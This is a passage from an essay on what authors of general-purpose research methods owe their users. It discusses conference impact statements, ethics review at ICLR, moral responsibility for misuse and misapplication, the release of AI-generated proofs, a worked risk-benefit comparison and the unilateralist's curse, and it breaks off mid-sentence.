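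Rissanen and Marttinen tested this on data where they knew the true effect. When all the variables followed bell curves and were linearly related, the estimates approached the true effect as the amount of data grew. When the variables could take only two values, the estimates settled close to the true effect but never reached it, while estimates from an older formula did. They also added near-copies of the proxies, as might happen if a hospital recorded almost the same information twice. CEVAE then put so much weight on reproducing the proxies that it made no use of the hidden factor, and its estimate converged to the wrong value.

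Halving the weight on the proxies fixed that example, but no single weight gave consistently correct results on semi-artificial data based on a study of premature infants. Some failures gave no visible sign of error. In one experiment with a simplified version of the model, a fit with the wrong causal effect and a fit with the right one had indistinguishable evidence lower bounds (the quantity that the software maximises).

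In their impact statement, Rissanen and Marttinen warned that practitioners might become "overly reliant on the claims" that such methods need very few assumptions, and might then think less carefully about the assumptions they do need. This could lower the quality of research in fields such as epidemiology. They asked researchers to state the limitations realistically and make the assumptions explicit. Their warning describes misapplication almost exactly, and readers can learn from the rest of the paper when to expect it. But they were examining a method that other people had invented, which is easier to be frank about, and a critical paper has to report failures to be worth publishing.

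The two more recent papers discuss impact less. Fang and colleagues answered "N/A" to the impact question in their checklist, saying they saw no clear pathway to harms or benefits "tied exclusively to our contributions". The same could be said of almost any general-purpose method, because it does nothing until somebody supplies data and a purpose. They acknowledged under limitations that their guarantees rest on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. If the assumptions fail, the paper's prediction intervals could be too narrow, or its tests of which variables matter could pick out the wrong one. NeurIPS asks authors to consider this kind of harm from incorrect results.

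Rudoler and colleagues studied techniques, such as stopping training early, that keep a neural network simple without an explicit penalty. Their method estimates the penalty that would have had the same effect. They too answered "N/A" to the impact question. They explained that the method could speed up the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", but that none of these risks was specific to their work. Strictly speaking, "N/A" was the wrong answer, since NeurIPS defines it as meaning that the work has no effect on society. But their explanation is fair as a statement about malicious use, and they disclosed more than the exemption requires.

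It leaves out a risk that is specific to this method and that the paper documents. When Rudoler and colleagues applied their method to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, the penalty they estimated accounted for only a small part of the effect. They then trained networks with the penalty instead of dropout, and these networks didn't match the test performance of the originals. They provide a score for how well a penalty fits, and warn that a high score alone doesn't prove the match. Someone who ignored the score could misread an expensive training run.

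These four papers can't show how common such answers are or whether statements have become worse, and Tan and Hooker worked on both of the recent ones. The answers do suggest that the rules now work differently for general-purpose methods. In 2020 NeurIPS let authors of such methods skip the whole discussion. The current exemption is much smaller, but a short "N/A" in the checklist can have the same result.

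### Does ethics review change the research?

Reviewers can object to a poor answer, but authors may respond by improving the answer without changing the research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often this happens. It studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) because ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

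Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that at least one reviewer had flagged for ethics review. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a catalogue of research for later versions of these papers and compared each likely match by hand, which left 446 that they were confident were resubmissions. For each one, they checked whether the authors had changed the part of the work that had concerned the reviewer.

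| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Changes to both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly a change of procedure | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly a change of method | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did nothing visible about the concern or mainly changed how they wrote about it. In the other 17%, they changed the work, for example by removing information that identified people, adding a safety test or restricting access to data.

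The 17% could understate the effect of ethics flags. Nishi and colleagues point out that they would miss any project that its authors abandoned because of a flag, and they traced only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. If authors had abandoned just 100 of the 1,411 untraced papers for that reason, the share of projects changed by a flag, among those with a known outcome, would rise from 17% to 32%. The study also leaves out the 641 other flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers, because doing so could still get them into the conference.

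The figure could also be too high, because some authors would have made the same changes anyway, and there was no comparison group of similar papers without flags. Some flags are mistaken, so an unchanged paper is not always a failure. Four researchers classified the papers and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they report no measure of how often they agreed. They expect the same pattern at NeurIPS and ICML, which have similar review processes, although the percentages may differ.

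Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers to find out why so little changed. Authors often made partial concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might well not mention it. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a higher score than those who had not raised the concern.

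The researchers also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared peer review to a "coin flip", and another described it as "really about an editorial process". Their accounts are consistent with the larger sample, though three volunteers can't represent the field.

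For general-purpose methods, the most interesting group may be the 153 papers whose authors mainly changed the wording. Nishi and colleagues don't count this as a change to the research, which is reasonable when the concern is that a data set violates people's privacy, because rewriting a paragraph doesn't protect them. When the concern is misapplication, new wording can be the remedy. If a reviewer persuades authors to state that their fast approximation understates the influence of unusual data points, a careful reader is less likely to misuse it, even though the algorithm stays the same. The study doesn't report how many of the 153 changes were of this kind, or how many of the flagged papers presented general-purpose methods.

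Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences review the ethics of a project before its authors collect data and run experiments, when they can still change course. This would help with privacy or consent, but less with an acceleration technique, because its authors may learn where it fails only from the experiments. Their other main proposal, which suits such techniques better, would require authors to tell the next conference they submit to, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded to it. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the paper still included a warning that the authors had promised to add.

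## What is an author responsible for when others use the method?

An author can follow every conference rule and still share the blame for what people later do with a method. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some faulty action. Authors who reject responsibility usually deny either that they caused the harm or that they were at fault. They argue that the user caused it, that hundreds of papers caused it together, or that nobody could have seen it coming.

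### "Matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink"

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who work on software that writes text. Of the 400 to 500 people on a mailing list, 23 replied. One called the question about harmful effects ridiculous, saying that the harm anyone can do with "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink" depends on how creative they want to be. Another wrote that people could use any technology maliciously and that text generation was nothing special.

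These replies rest on the fact that a tool has no purposes of its own, so a harmful use happens only because somebody chooses it. Because people are responsible for the harms they freely choose, the argument goes, the user alone is responsible.

The word "alone" doesn't follow, because two people can be responsible for the same harm. Suppose a customer asks a locksmith which neighbours are away this week and then asks to buy a set of lock picks. If the locksmith sells them and the customer commits a burglary, the customer chose to do it, but the locksmith is partly to blame. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher and one of Cooper's co-authors, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet can cause a death but can't intend one. That is a good reason to blame people instead of objects, but it doesn't settle whether to blame the shooter, the gun seller, or both.

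The locksmith is to blame because of what the customer said. Someone who releases an optimiser has usually heard nothing like that, and knows no more about a future swindler than the company that supplies the swindler's electricity. When the misuse is malicious, the argument from neutrality is therefore usually right about who deserves most of the blame, though it supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents draw.

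The argument that a method is neutral, and that only its users are responsible for harm, fails for misapplication because nobody chose the harm. An analyst who runs a fast approximation wants the right answer. People choose whether to use a match to light a candle or burn down a barn, but if the matches sometimes explode, the manufacturer can't blame a customer who only wanted to light a candle.

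### Many hands

In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, and called the first the problem of *many hands*. So many people contribute to a complex system that when it does harm, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". Nissenbaum presented this as a problem to solve. Authors can turn it into an excuse:

1. A harm such as cheap voice fraud depends on hundreds of papers.
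2. Without any one of them, the harm would have been about the same.
3. Nobody is responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway.
4. So no author is responsible.

The third premise is false as a general rule, because it would clear all ten people who push a car off a cliff when nine would have been enough. Unlike those ten, who knew what they were doing, an author whose method saves 20% of a computation has a legitimate purpose and no part in anyone's plan. The author's better defence is therefore that they were not at fault. This makes the conclusion roughly right for small speed-ups that criminals later exploit, which are most of the cases, even though the argument is bad. Any duty to watch the combined effect of such speed-ups falls more naturally on funders and conferences, which see hundreds of these papers. The second premise can also fail, for example when a method makes an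 infeasible task feasible.

When a method is misapplied, the resulting error can often be traced to that method rather than to the progress of the whole field, as when an approximation understates uncertainty. The harm still depends on what several other people do, including the programmer who packages the method, the analyst who runs it and the journal that publishes the result. Cooper and colleagues discuss this problem for general-purpose machine-learning toolkits, whose producers design them for many uses while each user has one in mind. It is hard to separate the producer's responsibility to state the limits of appropriate use from the user's responsibility to stay within them. Cooper and colleagues argue that at least part of the blame could lie with the producer if the producer left the intended use vague.

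A sensible way to divide responsibility is by what each person could have known and changed. In brain imaging, the people who derived the cluster formula could have stated its assumptions prominently, FSL's developers could have chosen a stricter default, and researchers could have changed the setting themselves. Any of them could have prevented many false alarms, and none of them is excused because the others also failed to.

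### What could the author have foreseen?

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argues that scientists answer for some effects they never intended. Douglas takes two definitions from Feinberg. People are *reckless* if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if they create one without realising it but should have known better. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they never thought about the fire spreading, and reckless if they thought about it and didn't care. (Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the benefits.)

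Some scientists have claimed to be exempt from this responsibility. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that the search for knowledge could accept no handicaps. Douglas replies that we already put other values above knowledge, since we don't let scientists test chemicals on children. Douglas also compares scientists with defence lawyers, who don't have to report a client's past crimes. Lawyers can be exempt because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the corresponding job in science. An overseer who took it on would have to follow every project and have the power to change it at each decision, and scientists would lose their independence.

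This argument is strongest for choices inside the research, such as which approximation to make and which failures to investigate. It is weaker for crimes that people commit with a finished method, because police, regulators and banks are already responsible for preventing fraud. Douglas accepts that people outside science may be able to control how others apply science as technology.

To decide how much an author should have foreseen, Douglas would ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have thought of. Douglas expects this to be easier to establish for scientists than for most people, because scientists routinely discuss the implications of their work. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that computer scientists do so. It reports interviews with 20 of them at North American research universities. All 20 thought it important to consider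 unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work have some, but none looked for them proactively. Four said they spent no time considering them.

Some interviewees relied on the boards that review human-subjects research, although US rules don't allow those boards to consider effects on society at large. Others trusted their own good intentions or thought their work too obscure to matter. One said that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news probably wouldn't use their model.

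The standard has to be what a researcher could have found with a reasonable effort. "Reasonable" can't mean "usual", because then nobody would be negligent in a field where nobody thinks about consequences. The interviews by Do and colleagues suggest that a modest effort can sometimes achieve a lot. One researcher discovered in a user test that an app for sharing content showed some people unsuitable material, and another changed research topics after reading comments on Reddit. But the study covered only people whose applied research could lead to systems for the public. Someone who writes an optimiser has no comparable group of users to test it on.

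Do and colleagues also distinguish *unanticipated* from *unintended* consequences, which people often confuse. Unanticipated consequences, which the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about in 1936, are those nobody foresaw. Unintended consequences also include those that somebody foresaw but didn't want, so saying "I didn't mean it to happen" doesn't answer a charge of recklessness. One interviewee had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The interviewee remarked that this was "kind of why they were funding us", so the effect was foreseeable.

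For most general-purpose methods, an author can foresee malicious use only vaguely. Someone will probably use a faster optimiser for something bad, for example, but the author can't act on a prediction that general. The author's responsibility grows with specific knowledge, such as knowledge of a funder's purpose or of a short path from the method to a known kind of abuse. Authors can often foresee misapplication in much more detail, because it depends on the method's own weaknesses.

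### The duty to warn honest users

Suppose an author spends three days finding out that a new method gives intervals that are too narrow when the data include repeated measurements of the same people. A warning would take ten minutes to write. Without it, 50 users with such data would need 150 days in total to rediscover the problem, and most would never look for it because nothing in the output seems wrong. An author who knows about the failure and keeps quiet is reckless by Douglas's definitions, and one who never tried an obvious test is negligent.

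Douglas thinks scientists are best placed to see the possible errors in their own work. But an author knows the method without knowing every user's data, so can't guarantee that every application will succeed. The author owes users the information they need to check whether the method works on their own data. If the author gives a clear warning and a user ignores it, the user bears most of the blame.

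Authors may fear that admitting a weakness will get their paper rejected, and the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed described a profession that rewards fast publication. Looking for unknown failures also takes time and computing power, so the duty to report known failures should be much stricter than the duty to search for new ones. A warning can occasionally help an attacker. Someone who wants to sabotage training data could learn from Rubinstein and Hopkins that the standard influence estimate understates the effect of a mislabelled picture. But their paper also gives defenders a correction they wouldn't otherwise have.

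Two of Nissenbaum's other barriers are ways to evade this duty. The first is to treat faults as inevitable "bugs". Cooper and colleagues point out that this excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because statistical methods are bound to make some errors. A 95% interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, and nobody is at fault when it does. But if a shortcut makes it miss far more often, as mean-field inference can, an author who knew this can't blame chance. The second is to sell or distribute software under terms that deny all liability. A general warning that a method "may fail in some cases" is much like such terms, because it protects the author while the user still doesn't know which cases to worry about.

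Authors have a weaker and narrower duty regarding malicious use, because they know little about the criminals and a warning won't stop them. They shouldn't design or promote a method for a harmful purpose, or ignore specific evidence that someone intends to use it for one.

### May an author release what nobody understands?

An author can't disclose failure modes that nobody knows about. Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in 2026, when AI systems began to produce important proofs that no human had understood. OpenAI announced in September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it had begun training in late August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

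*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from a long-standing norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent, unpaid group that several mathematicians set up instead of an advisory board OpenAI had approached them about. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated results and received over 600 replies.

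If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, AGMAI recommends the traditional route of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI still recommends that the company behind it release it as soon as possible. The company should also search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, have the proof written up readably, explain how it chose the problem, and fund, but not direct, the work of understanding the result.

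AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, which could be less than half. The respondents were volunteers answering questions about one specific case. The recommendations are therefore better evidence of what a group of eminent mathematicians considers responsible than of what the whole profession wants.

A week later OpenAI published hundreds of results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. It followed some parts of that advice more closely than others.

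| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and continued to look for alternatives |
| Computer-checked proofs as far as possible | Published them for many of the results and promised more |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
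| Funding that independent nonprofits distribute | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a more relaxed view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He was replying to a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, who had argued that mathematics is about understanding and that AI companies' goals were badly out of line with it. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that "a village of mathematicians" can develop that understanding after a result appears. Humans proved the classification of finite simple groups, yet the proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested.

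The comparison is only partly convincing, because the proofs in the classification had human authors who could answer questions about them. But other historical examples support Nguyen. *Applied mathematics has met the machine before* (Dutykh, 2026) describes a 1955 computer experiment at Los Alamos that surprised the people who ran it and led to a new branch of pure mathematics. Nobody would have benefited if they had withheld the result until they could explain it.

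A strict rule that methods must be understood before release would also have delayed general-purpose methods, Muon by at least two years and the LASSO shortcut by eight. It might have delayed explanations of how they work too, since theorists tend to study methods that people already use.

But a strange method differs from a strange proof because other people rely on its answers while statisticians are still trying to understand it. A strange proof mainly takes up the time of the mathematicians studying it. In brain imaging, many laboratories had already published results with the lax setting before the test that exposed the false alarms.

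AGMAI's rules for results that nobody understands are therefore a better model for methods than the traditional norm. An author may release a method without knowing why it works, but should say so plainly and report what the tests covered. Just as AGMAI asks for the number of unsolved problems, an author should report the number of data sets on which the method did badly. Academics can also share code and failed runs and answer questions, though few could fund a conference.

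Someone must at least have checked the work. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes reviewing for SODA, a leading conference on algorithms. One submission's authors admitted that language models had written all of it and that they had never read it themselves. They wanted to see whether it would get past the referees. Another submission received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages, although the later proofs had no substance. If a company had adopted either algorithm, no author could have explained what to do when something went wrong.

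### What a machine-checked proof settles

Nguyen's case for using proofs that nobody understands depends on formal verification. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the stated assumptions. If the check succeeds, the theorem is correct as stated. This removes one important reason for requiring authors to understand a proof, which is that it might contain a mistake.

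People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the paper claims in English, which is why AGMAI asks for files that link the two. A user then has to decide whether the theorem applies. Take a standard result about the average $\bar x$ of $n$ measurements. If the measurements are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interval

$$\bar x\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

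contains the true mean 95% of the time. A computer can check the proof. Now suppose a clinic has 100 blood-pressure readings, ten from each of ten patients, and readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then $1+9\times0.5=5.5$ times as large as the formula assumes, and the interval contains the true mean only about 60% of the time. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this clinic.

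Recht (2026), in *Applied Pure Mathematics*, describes the same gap in compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Its theorems "always assumed things about reality that couldn't be verified" or called for impractical equipment, but they gave engineers ideas to try, and the theory contributed to faster MRI scans. Recht also remarks that the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem revealed nothing about how real fluids behave.

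A correct guarantee can also be too weak to use, like the early bound for the LASSO shortcut. A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover the program that people run unless somebody has verified the code. Dutykh expects applied mathematicians to benefit from AI if they keep their usual standards of *verification and validation*, which broadly means checking that a program solves its equations correctly and that the equations describe the real problem. A proof in Lean can help with the first check, but the second needs real-world evidence. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, likewise recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding it.

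Proof that a method is correct can help people who want to use it maliciously. If someone proved that a fast algorithm could break a widely used encryption scheme, attackers would know that it worked.

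## How can an author weigh the risk against the benefit?

An author can rarely measure the consequences of a method before releasing it. But they can list the ways of releasing it, roughly estimate the risk and benefit of each, and see which assumptions would change the choice.

Authors have more options than publishing or withholding their work. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish what authors release, when they release it and to whom. An author might publish a paper without code, give the code only to people who ask for it, or wait until a fixed date or until another group publishes the same technique.

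Each form of release helps different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An expert programmer can rebuild a method from the paper, so publishing the code as well mainly helps people with less skill, whether they are honest analysts or criminals.

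### A worked comparison

For each option, the author needs three estimates: how many people would get a sound answer that they wouldn't otherwise have had, how many would get a wrong answer without noticing, and how much extra harm malicious users could do. The baseline for all three is what would happen if the author released nothing.

The figures below are invented and build on the earlier example: 1,000 uses a year, of which 800 are sound and 180 end in hidden errors. A diagnostic would cut the share of errors that go undetected from 90% to 30%, and withholding the code would halve the number of uses. None of these analyses would have been feasible without the method. The last column assumes that one hidden error does enough harm to cancel the benefit of two sound uses.

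| Option, first year | Sound uses | Hidden errors | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 800 | 180 | 440 |
| Paper and code with a diagnostic | 800 | 60 | 680 |
| Paper only | 400 | 90 | 220 |
| Six-month delay, then code with a diagnostic | 400 | 30 | 340 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagnostic wins easily here, but the weight of two was arbitrary. If one hidden error cancels out $h$ sound uses, releasing the code without a diagnostic does more good than harm only when

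$$800-180h>0,\quad\text{or}\quad h<4.4.$$

The diagnostic raises the limit to 13.3. A method that recommends films is probably well below the limit even without the diagnostic. One that sets drug doses could be above the limit even with it, and in that case the author should not release the method in either form.

Publishing the paper without the code is never the best choice on these figures, because it halves the benefit and the harm together. Releasing the code is better if it does more good than harm, and releasing nothing is better if it does more harm than good. Publishing only the paper can be the better choice if it discourages careless users more than careful ones. Suppose that people who have to write their own code read the assumptions first, and only 10% of the remaining 500 uses fall outside the scope conditions. That leaves 450 sound uses and 45 hidden errors. An author who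 couldn't build a diagnostic should then prefer to publish only the paper when $h$ is between 2.6 and 10. But people who write their own code also introduce mistakes, which could cancel out this advantage.

The diagnostic helps only if people run it. If fewer than three quarters of users do, more than 90 hidden errors remain. That is more hidden errors than releasing the paper alone would leave, though there are still twice as many sound uses.

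Delay is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discuss malicious use, but they note that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, researchers could fix the defect before publishing. In the example, the author could instead release the code now and add the diagnostic six months later, which gives a net benefit of 560 in the first year, compared with 340 for waiting. Waiting is better if $h$ is above 4.4, because the first six months would then do more harm than good. It is also better if many people would keep using the first version after the diagnostic came out.

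The comparison also depends on what users would have done without the new method. Suppose that half of them would have relied on an older approximation, with 450 sound results and 50 hidden errors. Releasing the new method with its diagnostic then adds only 350 sound results and 10 hidden errors. If the older approximation had produced more than 60 hidden errors, the release would have reduced the total number of hidden errors.

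Malicious use can reverse the ranking. Suppose the method also lets criminals, whom the diagnostic doesn't hinder, do harm equal to the benefit of $M$ sound uses a year, and nine tenths of this harm comes from people who can run code but can't write it. With $h=2$, code with a diagnostic has a net benefit of $680-M$, and the paper alone has $220-0.1M$. The paper alone is better once $M$ exceeds about 511, and no release is better once it exceeds 2,200. For an ordinary optimiser that saves 20% of a computation and brings a harmful task forward by about a month, $M$ is probably small. For a method that lets unskilled people do something new, as LoRA did, $M$ could be large enough to change which option is best.

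A single total of risk and benefit also does not show who gains and who loses. Analysts get most of the sound results, while undetected errors may harm patients who never chose the method.

### "Someone else would publish it soon"

In the example so far, nobody else releases the same method if the author doesn't. Authors who want to publish something risky often argue that someone else would release it anyway.

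The best data on how often competitors publish first come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit dates to find teams that had independently finished the same work. Only about 5% of 67,297 projects were in such a race. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 authors in the field, who on average put the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, while the rate in the database was 3%. So when scientists say that someone else is about to publish, they may sincerely believe it but be wrong.

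Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several studies and found that 2–3% was a plausible rate of simultaneous discovery for academic papers. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is $q$ each year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is

$$(1-q)^{20}.$$

If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy found that ideas whose importance is obvious in advance attract more competitors. An author who worries about misuse because they expect a method to spread widely should therefore expect more competition than the average author faces.

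These rates probably understate how replaceable a fast method is, because they cover only cases where two teams made the same discovery, such as describing the same protein. Someone who wants to train a model faster can use any of several unrelated optimisers.

The data also come from before AI systems could do much research. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that in July 2026, two teams using the same OpenAI model submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and 18 minutes apart. One of the researchers, Prabhanjan Ananth, had expected something like this because "everybody has access to it". The teams weren't fully independent, since a member of each had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month.

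*AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on AI companies' overlaps with scientists' work, describes another near collision. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced progress on the Navier–Stokes problem on September 7th, and OpenAI announced its solution the next day. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on material his team had entered into OpenAI's tools, and the company denied it. The article also quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who thinks AI agents are still poor at coming up with the questions that drive science. If she is right, AI can replace the answer to a well-known open question much more easily than an idea nobody has thought to look for. But these cases became news because they were striking, so they can't show how often such collisions happen.

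Even when someone else would soon publish the same method, that doesn't justify a release that would do more harm than good. If a rival would publish in a month, publishing now adds only a month of harm and a month of benefit. Both shrink by the same proportion, so the harm still outweighs the benefit, though the net harm is smaller.

Shevlane and Dafoe go further and say that authors should leave the likely publications of other researchers out of the decision. An author should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This prevents a situation in which ten groups all publish something dangerous because each expects the other nine to do so. It is a good way to choose a rule for a conference or a funder. It is less convincing for one author in a field with no such rule, who could give up a year's work and delay the method by a week. (Shevlane and Dafoe do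 let authors consider whether attackers would discover the method by themselves.)

Even when a rival is likely to release the same method, an author has no excuse for omitting a warning and has a reason to publish it sooner. The rival's paper might not contain one, since the rival may not have run the test that exposed the failure and has little to gain from reporting it. In the worked example, a rival who released the code without a diagnostic would leave 180 hidden errors a year. An author who released it first with a diagnostic would leave 60, provided that users adopted that version.

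### Information hazards

Withholding a method keeps true and usually useful information from people. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of Bostrom's categories apply to methods. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as working code. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out a dangerous possibility, even one already public, because this saves an adversary the trouble of searching for it.

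Withholding code reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard, because the paper still shows that the speed-up works. Announcing that the code is too dangerous to release also creates an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire because they suggest the secret is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An author who withholds something for safety may do better to say little about why.

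But silence can leave potential victims unprepared. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that public concern about voice imitation might persuade telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number. The author could instead tell the companies privately, but for a new optimiser it is seldom clear which companies to tell.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers malicious use better than misapplication. If a misapplied method produces an interval that is too narrow, that interval is false information, which Bostrom sets aside, and the remedy is usually to publish more about the method. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a hazard against the benefits of publishing, deliberately leaving that for later work.

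### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups have independently found the same method, and its release would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

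The 65% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If they all read the same papers and shared the same blind spot, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure could be as low as 10%.

One careful group can do little about the curse alone. If it judged perfectly, the other nine would still have a 61% chance of releasing the method. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a *principle of conformity*, under which everyone in this position becomes less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to apply it:

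- The groups can share their data and reasoning, although this may spread the very information they are worried about.
- Each group can demand a wider margin of safety. In one model, where the true value and each group's error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, two groups should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.
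- They can hold a majority vote. In the example, the chance that six or more of the ten groups would wrongly vote for release is about 1 in 6,800.
- A group that can't contact the others can imagine how they would vote, and follow the imagined majority.

The last of these is the most practical for an author, who often doesn't know who else has the method. Asking a few colleagues who have no stake in the paper is a rough substitute for the vote.

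The same arithmetic applies to needless secrecy. Suppose release would be beneficial, but any one of ten co-authors, managers and lawyers can block it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Someone who wants to avoid both errors should therefore be as suspicious of one person's veto as of one person's decision to release.

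Secrecy has other drawbacks. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restricting research can concentrate power in a few groups and make the public think an advance is more threatening than it is. When a method is poorly understood, secrecy also stops outsiders from finding its failures.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. It cites people who did good by acting alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have done good overall in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that the old pressure against it may have weakened now that scientists win prizes for originality. This reply is persuasive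 in computing, because careers depend on publishing first and because Hill and Stein's survey suggests that researchers overestimate the danger of waiting.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials should catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, weakly regulated areas and small risks of disaster. General-purpose methods are weakly regulated, and an analyst can use one the day it appears, without anything like a drug trial first. But a flawed optimiser seldom causes a disaster, and the author can publish a correction. For most methods, the curse is therefore a reason to get a second opinion, and only occasionally to withhold anything.

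### When the numbers are guesses

Authors don't know how many people will use a method, what share will misapply it or how much harm an error will do. The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey overestimated a risk in their own field ninefold, though they had far more experience of publishing than an author has of other people's mistakes with a method.

A rough threshold avoids some of this difficulty. In the worked example, the author only needs to judge whether a hidden error is likely to do more harm than 4.4 sound uses do good. A more precise estimate could change the decision only if the plausible answers fall on both sides of that threshold, and in that case the author knows which number to investigate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) suggests that benchmarks or outside expert panels could set an acceptable level of risk, which would at least treat similar papers alike. But somebody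 still has to estimate a paper's risk before comparing it with that level.

Users can supply facts about their fields that the author lacks. An epidemiologist could say at once whether medical data often contain repeated measurements of the same patients, and what happens when an interval is too narrow. Ovadya and Whittlestone also recommend consulting subject-matter experts about malicious use, and suggest that institutions find and perhaps pay the experts so that each researcher doesn't have to. A general-purpose method has too many possible users to consult them all, so it makes sense to start with fields that already use similar methods and in which errors would do serious harm.

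A small trial shows what people do, which may differ from what they say they would do. The author could give the method and its documentation to ten intended users, let them apply it to their own data, and compare the results with a slower, more reliable method. If 20% of users would misapply it, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

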